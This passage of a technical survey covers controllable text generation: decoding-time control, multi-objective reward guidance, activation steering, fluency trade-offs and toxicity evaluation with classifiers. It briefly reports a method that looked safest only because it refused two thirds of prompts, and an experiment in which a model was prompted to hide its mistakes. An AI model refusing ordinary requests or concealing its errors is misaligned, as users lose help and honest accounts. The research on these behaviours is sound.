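Decoding-time control made such compromises easy to change. DExperts could use the same two sentiment models to make text more positive or more negative by changing the sign of the control strength. Liu and colleagues suggested that an aggressive marketing pitch might need a higher setting than a friendly chatbot. Preference fine-tuning, by contrast, normally sets the compromise during training. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars, and a more helpful answer is also more harmful.

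Users could also combine controls by adding their log-probabilities. If a user wants text with two attributes, $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a,b) \propto p(x)\,p(a,b \mid x)$$

Separate classifiers supply $p(a \mid x)$ and $p(b \mid x)$, but not the probability of both attributes together. Multiplying the two is correct only under conditional independence:

$$p(a,b \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\,p(b \mid x)$$

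This means that, once the text is known, learning that it has one attribute says nothing more about whether it has the other. Taking logarithms then gives the additive rule:

$$\log p(x \mid a,b) = \log p(x) + \log p(a \mid x) + \log p(b \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The assumption is often harmless for finished text. If the text settles whether each attribute is present, both probabilities are 0 or 1 and their product is exactly right. But a decoder has to score unfinished text, and the possible endings can link the attributes. Suppose it must choose between two openings that the base model considers equally likely:

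| Opening | Helpful endings | Harmless endings | Product | Endings that are both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 40% |

Every ending of A is either helpful or harmless, but never both. B's helpful endings are also its harmless ones. When the user wants both attributes, the additive rule still chooses A 61% of the time, while the exact rule always chooses B. A predictor trained on the combination would avoid choosing A, but ten attributes form 45 pairs, and training a predictor for each pair would give up much of the convenience of separate controls.

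Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to be linked in practice. Fu and colleagues scored Phi-2's responses for both and found correlations of −0.51 on one dataset and −0.61 on another. These correlations are across responses to many prompts rather than different continuations of the same prompt, but they still make it doubtful that the two attributes are independent.

Using rewards avoids part of the problem, because a developer can define the goal as a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. Adding the weighted rewards of complete responses is then correct by definition. The expected rewards in Controlled Decoding also add correctly, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Soft values do not, because each is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so a decoder that adds separate soft values can make the same mistake as in the example.

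Liu and colleagues noted that DExperts could add the logits of several experts and subtract those of several anti-experts, but they did not test this.

### Combined objectives return

By 2025, combining objectives during decoding had become an active research topic again, with reward models in place of attribute classifiers. The simplest method extends the token-level reward models of GenARM. If $\pi_i$ is the reward model for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that the user gives it, the decoder uses

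$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)\prod_i \pi_i(y_t)^{w_i/\beta}$$

where every probability depends on the prompt and the response so far. This is again a weighted sum of log-probabilities. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, identify two problems with it. The decoder has to run a separate reward model for every objective, and because nobody trained those models to work together, their scores can conflict.

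PARM trains one reward model for all the objectives and gives it the user's weights as an input. The weights change a small matrix inside the reward model, so one model can represent many compromises, and the computation needed to run it doesn't grow with the number of objectives. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses the same internal features for all objectives, and rescales and shifts them according to the user's weights. With both methods, a 7-billion-parameter reward model could guide a frozen model with 65 billion parameters. Developers still have to train the reward model on every objective in advance, so both methods are less flexible than adding a new expert whenever a user needs one.

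Other methods change how the objectives or models are combined. Chakraborty and colleagues take several models already aligned for different purposes and choose one for each token, according to the expected reward of the finished answer. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) lets a user weight the reward models that guide a frozen model. For personalisation, *EXACT* (2026) learns a user's preferred attributes from pairwise choices. It also accounts for how one person's preferences can differ between topics, which a single set of weights would miss.

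### A test of adjustable objectives

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, September 2026) shows both the appeal of adjustable objectives and the difficulty of making the adjustments work. The system used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose seven candidates for each next step of a response. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored the candidates using three small sets of add-on weights, trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system put the three sets of scores on a common scale, compared the candidates in pairs, and sampled the next step, favoring the winners.

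The evaluation covered seven combinations of weights, each tested on 120 prompts, and a larger Qwen model judged the responses. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a very low score on one measure lowers it sharply.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unmodified 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of several complete responses | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
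| Averaging the add-on weights | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| Mixing the models' predictions | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Every rival method scored below the unmodified model. Mixing predictions gave the safest responses, but only because the system refused two thirds of the prompts. Some of Swiss-Knife's advantage may have come from the 3-billion-parameter model that proposed its text rather than from the scoring. That model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, and the comparison did not include it alone.

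The requested weights had little measurable effect. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 under two mixed settings. Across the seven settings, the overall score varied by 0.028, about the same as the 0.030 for the unmodified model, which did not use the weights. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering was weak and that seven settings are too few to measure it well.

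Putting the scores on a common scale mattered much more. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much between candidates as the honesty scores. Without rescaling, giving each objective a third of the weight would have left honesty with only about 9% of the influence. In a test on half of the prompts, removing the rescaling lowered the overall score from 0.741 to 0.524. The test also removed rescaling from a later step in the system, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the imbalance between objectives.

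Replacing one objective with another took 0.05 milliseconds, far less than retraining would. But the system generated only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model, so a 300-token answer would take more than two minutes instead of about 12 seconds. Karmakar and colleagues recommend the system when objectives change faster than developers can retrain a model and generation speed is not the main constraint.

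## Fluency: what stronger control costs

Besides slowing generation, decoding-time control can damage the text. Researchers found that raising the control strength produces more of the desired attribute, but past some point the text becomes less fluent, less relevant or less accurate. They found this with weighted decoding, with experts and anti-experts, and with steering vectors.

### Rare words in a chatbot

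See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, studied a chatbot that made small talk in the role of an assigned character. It often gave dull replies, such as "I like all kinds of music." To make the replies more specific, they used weighted decoding with a feature that measured each word's rarity from 0 to 1. Altogether they tested 28 configurations of the chatbot and its controls. More than 100 people rated each one after a six-turn conversation, mostly on four-point scales. These are the average ratings for different weights on rarity:

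| Weight | Average word rarity | Engaging | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 3.34 | 3.33 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.78 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.89 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.99 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.91 |

At a weight of 4, the chatbot's words were on average about as rare as those in people's own replies, with almost no loss of fluency. Raising the weight to 8 lowered fluency by a full point. In one example, a user mentioned studying law, and at a weight of 7 the chatbot answered, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

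The sudden drop makes sense because the odds change exponentially with the weight. If one word has a rarity of 0.9 and another has a rarity of 0.2, a weight of 4 multiplies the odds of the rarer word against the more common one by about 16, and a weight of 8 multiplies them by about 270. A vocabulary contains thousands of rare words, most of which make no sense at any given point, and at the higher weight they can together become more likely than the sensible choices.

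The best weight also depended on what the researchers asked. When people compared pairs of conversations, they chose the chatbot with a weight of 6 as more interesting than the one with no rarity control 84.1% of the time. They chose the chatbot with a weight of 4 over the same baseline 75.5% of the time, although its fluency rating was better than that of the chatbot with a weight of 6.

A second control favoured words related to the user's last message. As its weight rose from 0 to 5, 10 and 13, the automatic measure of relatedness rose from 0.14 to 0.44, 0.67 and 0.73, but people's ratings of how well the chatbot listened fell from 3.37 to 3.27, 3.03 and 2.69. At high weights, the chatbot tended to list related words instead of answering. After reading 100 examples, See and colleagues had expected a weight of 5 to be an improvement, so even the researchers' reading was a poor guide to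 what users would like.

Stronger control could also improve fluency. When See and colleagues banned their chatbot from reusing any two-word sequence from its earlier replies, its fluency score rose from 3.23 to 3.64 and its engagingness score from 2.35 to 2.96. Good replies rarely need such repetition, so the ban removed few good options. Repetition control could still interfere with other controls, however. A version trained to ask a question in every reply did so 98% of the time, but only 80% with repetition control, which discouraged common phrases such as "do you" and "what is".

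See and colleagues also trained a version of the chatbot to accept a specificity setting as an input. Its fluency stayed between 3.60 and 3.65 at every setting, and they concluded that learned control is safer than altering the decoding. But the trained version's average rarity never went above 0.25. Near that level, its fluency was 3.61 and weighted decoding's was 3.52, a difference that could be chance. Training kept the chatbot from reaching extreme rarity, so the experiment can't show whether it would have stayed fluent there. Training also didn't teach the chatbot to relate its replies to the user's messages, which weighted decoding could force it to do.

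### Toxicity and perplexity on 10,000 prompts

DExperts (Liu et al.) compared several ways of making GPT-2 Large less toxic. The researchers took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from web text and generated 25 continuations of each. They measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
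| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

All three methods raised perplexity, but the table reports each at only one strength, so it does not show a trade-off between toxicity and fluency. At the settings chosen, DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi and raised perplexity less. PPLM raised perplexity about as much as DExperts but barely reduced toxicity.

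Some of these differences come from the settings. GeDi ran with its developers' recommended penalty on repeated tokens, which can raise perplexity by itself. Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's settings using only 20 prompts because it was so slow. A weaker GeDi or a better-tuned PPLM might have scored quite differently.

Liu and colleagues studied the trade-off by varying the strength of DExperts from 1.0 to 2.2 for toxicity and from −3.4 to 3.4 for sentiment. In both cases, perplexity rose smoothly as control increased. They chose 3.2 for sentiment because beyond about that point, each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in control.

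Higher perplexity did not necessarily mean worse text. In a human evaluation on 120 of the prompts, annotators rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. Any successful control makes a model write text it would otherwise write less often, so some increase in perplexity is expected even when the writing is good.

### Reward gained per unit of KL divergence

Preference fine-tuning led researchers to measure this tradeoff differently. The RLHF objective already includes a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, so they could compare methods by how much reward each gained for a given divergence. Mudgal and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, best-of-K sampling and their own Controlled Decoding this way, varying the strength of each method to trace a curve. A higher curve meant a better method. They credit this kind of plot to 2023 work by Gao and colleagues on reward models, so they took it from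 RLHF research rather than from the fluency curves of controllable generation.

Strength means something different for each method. For PPO and DPO it depends on the KL penalty, for token-level Controlled Decoding it is the multiplier on the value function, and for best-of-K it is the number of samples. The last of these has a simple upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL} \leq \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The bound on best-of-K's divergence is 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Mudgal and colleagues considered only divergences below 10 nats, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. Best-of-K would need about 60,000 samples for its bound to reach 10 nats.

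KL divergence puts decoding-time control and fine-tuning on the same scale without human ratings. Mudgal and colleagues describe it as a proxy for lost capabilities and over-optimisation of the reward, but it can be a poor one. If 1% of a base model's output has some attribute, any method that makes all of the output have it must diverge from the base model by at least $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Filtering reaches exactly this minimum without harming the text, since the base model wrote everything it keeps.

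Serious damage can occur even at a much smaller divergence. Suppose a method replaces 1% of a model's responses with one particular string of nonsense, to which the base model gives a probability of $e^{-100}$, and leaves the rest unchanged. The divergence is only about 0.94 nats, although one user in a hundred gets a useless answer. A reward–KL curve should therefore be reported with separate tests of text quality and the model's other abilities.

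### The alignment tax, lost variety and longer answers

OpenAI's researchers ran such tests on InstructGPT in 2022. They found that RLHF had made the model worse than GPT-3 at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a decline they called an "alignment tax". Strengthening the KL penalty reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on two of the reading tests. Mixing in some ordinary language-model training on GPT-3's original data worked better and reduced the reward only slightly, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tasks. It probably worked better because the KL penalty applies only to the kinds of prompts used in RLHF, so it does little to protect the model's behaviour on other tasks.

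Model size also mattered. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered small models' scores on many evaluations but raised the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when prompts included no worked examples.

Stronger control can also make a model's outputs less varied. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF helped models generalise to unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made their outputs considerably less varied. Decoding-time researchers had often measured variety alongside fluency. Liu and colleagues divided the number of distinct two-word sequences in each set of 25 continuations by the length of the text, and got 0.84 for DExperts and 0.85 for GPT-2. When they used only an anti-expert, the figure for three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73. In 2025, Kruszewski and colleagues still found the problem in proof-writing models.

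Answers also tended to grow longer. In another 2023 study, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the reward gained through RLHF came from increased length. In their evaluations, rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the supervised model. Developers did not set out to reward length, but people and automatic judges often prefer longer answers.

Evaluators have since begun to correct for this. AlpacaEval, a common test in which a language model compares two answers, now has a length-controlled version that researchers were still using in 2026. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but it does not stop training from making answers unnecessarily long.

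### Steering vectors follow the same curve

By 2025, researchers were measuring similar losses of fluency from activation steering. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5.

Quality fell substantially at steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction. At first the models invented facts that suited the attribute, for example to make a summary more positive. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the attribute. The invented facts are harder to detect, since a fluency score would not reveal them in a summary that reads well. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for readability, and larger models degraded less than small ones.

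Toxicity had the worst trade-off. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made its summaries noticeably toxic only at strengths of 2 and above, but their quality already dropped sharply at strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the need for such strong steering to the model's safety training.

Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control, at least in small models. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance. With Gemma 12B, the combination at a steering strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment as far as steering alone did at about 1.5.

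*Does Steering Break Your Model?* covers more methods and more kinds of damage. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures include fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Each method had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports these results for the 2-billion-parameter model, each at the strength that gave that method's best overall score. All three columns show changes on scales from 0 to 2:

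| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (13 concepts; the others used 50) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, learned steering at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

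The difference of means increased concept expression the least and lost the most fluency. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but its answers were less relevant to the instructions. On both models and at every strength, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. The result for supervised fine-tuning suggests that changing the weights can still make other aspects of the output worse, although the models were trained on one artificial concept at a time, not with RLHF for general helpfulness.

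Part of the lost relevance comes from the task itself. If an answer about arithmetic has to mention islands, even an ideal method may make it less relevant. But prompting reduced relevance by only 0.11 on the same task, so most of the loss under steering was avoidable.

Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline, so the improvement probably came from the vector's direction and not from small disturbances in general. Concepts seem to share parts of the activation space, and a vector for one can help or harm another.

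### What researchers dropped and relearned

The idea of staying near the base model carried over directly into RLHF, but the first activation-steering methods left out PPLM's KL term. Some later methods, including that of Entesari and colleagues, have restored a similar limit. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) limits which features can make up the steering vector. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Morise estimates how far each feature would move the model away from a reference collection of text and excludes those that would move it too far.

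Steering researchers also had to revive the practice of reporting whole trade-off curves. See and colleagues had published results at many control strengths in 2019, and Liu and colleagues had plotted their curves in 2021. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that existing steering benchmarks covered side effects only piecemeal, and that one of them tested each method at a single strength. It argues for comparing whole curves because a method can look good at one strength and poor at another. It also found that the ranking of methods changed with the side effect measured.

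Human rating is one older practice that has not fully returned. See and colleagues had over 100 people rate each configuration, but recent studies rely mainly on language models as judges, which makes it practical to test hundreds of concepts at many strengths.

### How a quality threshold changes the ranking

Many studies condense a curve into one number by reporting the strongest control a method achieves while quality stays above some threshold. Morise steered models to ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about its causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind, according to a judge, but eventually reduced fluency and adherence to the format. Morise's summary results include only settings that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and format on Llama, and at least 4.9 on Gemma. The different thresholds make the two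 models hard to compare.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how much this choice matters. They introduced a method called CCS and compared it with six others. For personality traits, their main results required scores of at least 85 out of 100 for both fluency and relevance. They then repeated the selection with other thresholds. The table gives the average percentage increase in the trait score over the unsteered models:

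| Method | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 85 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 37 | 34 | 29 | 17 |
| Linear-AcT | 26 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Principal components | 28 | 26 | 20 | 14 |
| Difference of means | 24 | 22 | 18 | 18 |

CCS comes first at 85 and third at 90. Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers, hardly changes, because most of its output already meets the stricter requirements. The averages in the last column are not fully comparable. At 90, Linear-AcT had no acceptable setting for one of the five traits on Gemma, so its average leaves that trait out, while the average for CCS includes it.

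On AxBench, a test with 50 varied concepts, CCS led at every threshold, but the size of its lead varied widely. With no threshold, CCS improved on the unsteered models by 404%, while its closest rival improved on them by 198%. When fluency and relevance both had to reach 1.6 out of 2, the figures were 91% and 87%. Only 11 concepts remained in the comparison at that threshold, and none remained at 1.7. A figure such as "twice as effective" is therefore meaningful only with its threshold.

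The threshold also depends on the judge. Twenty-three people rated 296 of the AxBench responses and gave 77% of them the highest score for fluency. The language model's fluency scores were 0.33 points lower on average and correlated only weakly with theirs, at 0.19. A threshold based on the model's scores could therefore reject text that readers would accept.

### Better directions and adaptive strength

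Supporters of steering can reply that much of this damage comes from crude vectors. If most of the positive examples for a concept are about sport, their average activation will contain sport as well as the concept. Increasing the steering strength then adds more of both. A cleaner vector would allow stronger control with the same damage.

CCS tries to remove the unwanted part. It first measures how far the average activation for the target concept is from the average over many concepts. Then it looks for directions $w$ (vectors of length 1) along which examples of the target vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little, by maximising

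$$w^\top S_t w - r\,w^\top \bar S w$$

Here $S_t$ describes how the target's examples spread around the common average, $\bar S$ is the mean spread for the other concepts, and $r$ sets how much shared variation counts against a direction. The steering vector keeps only the part of the original difference that lies along the best directions.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one cluster of topics. An unfiltered steering vector's score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. CCS scored 0.543 without topic labels, which was 88% of its score with balanced topics. This is good evidence that some of the harm from steering comes from irrelevant features in the vector and that a better direction can avoid it.

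In the human study, CCS expressed the concepts much better than the other steering methods but scored lower on fluency and relevance. On Gemma, its AxBench score was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for a simple prompt. It beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion, however. Those comparisons favour steering somewhat, because Xenos and colleagues chose each steering strength using the test results, while the prompt had no strength to adjust.

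Adaptive strength addresses a different source of damage, the unnecessary steering of text that is already acceptable. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a classifier to separate, for example, honest from dishonest responses. Let $\rho$ be an activation's position along the classifier's direction $\hat v$ (again of length 1), and $m$ the boundary between the two classes. If $\rho$ is below $m$, their mirror method changes the activation to

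$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

The first method moves only tokens below the boundary. With a boundary of 0 and $\alpha = 1$, it moves a token at −2 to 2 and a token at −0.1 to 0.1, and leaves a token at 1 where it is. A second method moves every token below the boundary to the same target position.

Herbster and colleagues tested both methods and a fixed vector on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose system prompt told it to hide its mistakes or dismiss users' feelings. All three made the model substantially more honest or compassionate, and coherence stayed at about 87 or higher out of 100 at the chosen settings. The coherence scores were similar partly because the researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the normal model's coherence.

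The methods differed more in their effects on unrelated abilities. The fixed vector lowered scores for general knowledge, conversation and instruction following even at its chosen settings, and performance collapsed at higher strengths. The mirror method preserved these abilities best. The second adaptive method also preserved them, except when it steered the Llama model towards honesty. There, the activations for neutral text were close to the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method steered much of the text it should have left alone. The mirror method probably avoided this problem because it made only small changes to tokens near the boundary.

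Better directions and adaptive strength therefore remove much of the quality loss from steering, but not all of it. A-PSR adjusts its strength from token to token, yet its answers still lost 0.48 points of relevance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* did not include CCS or the mirror method among its 23 methods, so it is unclear whether either could beat prompting on that paper's wider set of side effects.

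## Evaluation: when one classifier both guides and judges

A trade-off curve is only as reliable as the scores behind it. In controllable generation, those scores usually come from a classifier, and a similar classifier has often guided the generation. A system can then score well by exploiting mistakes the two classifiers share, even if the text doesn't satisfy readers.

A separate classifier is a better judge than the one that guided the system only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, and readers would call 100 of them positive. The guiding classifier accepts 90 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, and the system keeps only these 180 texts. The same classifier would rate all 180 positive, although readers would agree about only 90. A second classifier with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would accept 81 of the positive texts and 9 of the others,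 for a total of 90, the same number as readers. A second classifier trained on the same data might repeat most of the first one's mistakes and accept nearly all 180.

Early experiments often used judges closely related to the guide. Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment experts for DExperts on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the classifier that judged the results was trained on the same collection. They trained the toxicity experts on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit that also develops their toxicity judge, Perspective API. Because such classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also asked people to compare texts. Raters chose DExperts over GPT-2 as less toxic about 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. This difference is much smaller than in the automatic scores, but the raters saw randomly chosen texts, most of them probably harmless, while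 the automatic measures were based on the worst of 25.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test that most later work on toxicity adopted. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model continues each first half 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API then estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

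If $s_{jk}$ is the score of continuation $k$ for prompt $j$, and there are $M$ prompts, the main measure is the expected maximum toxicity:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{k} s_{jk}$$

The other measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For nontoxic prompts, GPT-2 scored 0.51 on the first measure and 0.48 on toxicity probability.

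Repeated sampling makes a small rate look large. If every continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, about 48% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. The expected maximum is also easy to misread, because Perspective's score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so an obvious mild insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

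The number of samples may have distorted one of the first results. PPLM had the lowest toxicity of the five detoxification methods that Gehman and colleagues tested, with a toxicity probability of 0.17, but it was so slow that they drew only 10 samples per prompt. In the example above, drawing 10 samples instead of 25 would lower the toxicity probability from 48% to 23% even with no control method. Unless Gehman and colleagues corrected for this, much of PPLM's apparent success came from the smaller number of samples. Liu and colleagues later found almost no improvement from PPLM.

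Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective API against their own judgment. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective API was less reliable on machine-written text before anyone optimised a model to score well on the API.

Researchers continued to rely on Perspective API. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes a program that searches for ways to provoke toxic replies from language models and uses Perspective API to score the replies. Such a search can exploit the opposite kind of classifier mistake by finding harmless replies that the classifier scores as toxic.

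### When the judge changes

Jigsaw retrains Perspective API from time to time and doesn't announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. The number of complete sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

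These updates changed how models compared with one another. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time, had scored its 37 models on different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place.

Comparisons between detoxification methods had the same problem. UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same text got 0.236 when it was rescored. The UDDIA paper had taken its baseline scores from the 2021 DExperts paper, so it was comparing scores from different versions of the judge. When every method was scored on the same date, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had before.

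Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts, recording when they were scored, and always rescoring older outputs. The prompts need rescoring too, because otherwise those that the new classifier version scores as harmless stay in the toxic group and make models look safer on toxic prompts than they are.

### Human ratings after detoxification

Sumanth Dathathri, PPLM's first author, also co-wrote *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether people agreed with low automatic toxicity scores. The researchers applied three methods to a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from its training data, used a classifier to choose among up to four complete samples, and applied PPLM. They trained a separate classifier for choosing samples to avoid using Perspective API for both selection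 and evaluation, but they did use Perspective API to filter the training data.

Combining the methods lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. At least three people then rated each of 300 outputs from every version of the model, in a sample that deliberately overrepresented high-scoring outputs. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so detoxification had worked. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

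The falling rate of toxicity partly explains this. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of all texts are toxic, about 81% of the flagged texts are toxic. If control reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only about 7% of the flagged texts are. Control based on a classifier similar to the judge also tends to remove the toxic texts that the judge would flag and leave the ones it would miss.

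The classifier's mistakes were systematic. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Toxicity classifiers also make more errors on some dialects. A model could therefore lower its score further by avoiding certain subjects and dialects, without its text becoming less offensive.

Sample length also affected the scores. A 20-token limit can cut a harmless word in the middle and leave a fragment that looks like an insult. Welbl and colleagues found that automatic scores and human ratings tended to agree more on longer samples.

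### Twelve systems under shared conditions

Researchers testing sentiment and topic control chose their own prompts and classifiers, so their results were hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tried to fix this by testing 12 systems in the same way. They began with 44 papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but found code and trained models for only 10. They kept eight of these and added two widely used baselines and two chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B.

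The prompts came from four collections, ranging from the 35 short openings used to test PPLM to 5,000 neutral web prompts. Lorandi and Belz ran each system with three random seeds and used three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic. Two of the sentiment classifiers, DistilBERT and T5, were trained on film reviews, and the third, DeBERTa, on Yelp reviews. The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment for the nine systems that can control it. The last two columns measure fluency, with lower perplexity and higher SLOR being better.

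| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 | 12.0 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 117.5 | 11.4 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 98.9 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B chat, prompt only | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Falcon 40B, prompt only | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 1,910.9 | 12.7 |
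| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 29.9 | 12.9 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 128.8 | 10.7 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 64.9 | 11.9 |

Prior CTG and DisCup guide GPT-2 with learned vectors placed before the prompt. BOLT learns numbers to add to the logits, and CAT-PAW uses weighted decoding and varies the strength of control as it generates the text.

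The choice of classifier matters most for GeDi, which would rank first by nearly five points using T5 alone but fourth using DeBERTa alone. GeDi's sentiment model was trained on film reviews, so it may make the same mistakes as the two classifiers that give GeDi high scores. But DeBERTa also has trouble recognising positive text. In a separate test on Yelp reviews, it recognised only 73% of the positive ones, and GeDi was already less successful with positive text than with negative. The results don't show which explanation matters more.

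Using three classifiers reduces the effect of one classifier's peculiarities, but not of mistakes that two of them share. With a majority vote instead of an average, GeDi would come first with 97.4%, because the two film-review classifiers can outvote the third. Lorandi and Belz therefore used the average.

Topic control raises a similar problem. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. So was GeDi's topic model, which scored 84.0%. Llama 2, which received only a topic name such as "World" in its prompt, scored 55.6%. Part of this difference may come from GeDi's training on AG News, where "World" means international news. PPLM scored 72.1%, but it had controls only for science and technology, the easiest of the four topics for every system.

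When a request combined a sentiment with a topic, Lorandi and Belz counted a text as successful only if it had both. Earlier papers had usually averaged the two success rates, which gives half credit for a negative text about sport when the user asked for a positive one. Prior CTG scored 75.2% by the older method, but only 53.9% of its texts met both requirements.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Their results support this for keywords, where one specialised system included every requested word, while Llama 2 did so in 27.6% of texts. But for sentiment, a plain request to Llama 2 came within two points of the best system. Both chat models tested date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how specialised systems would perform against current models.

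### A control strength of zero

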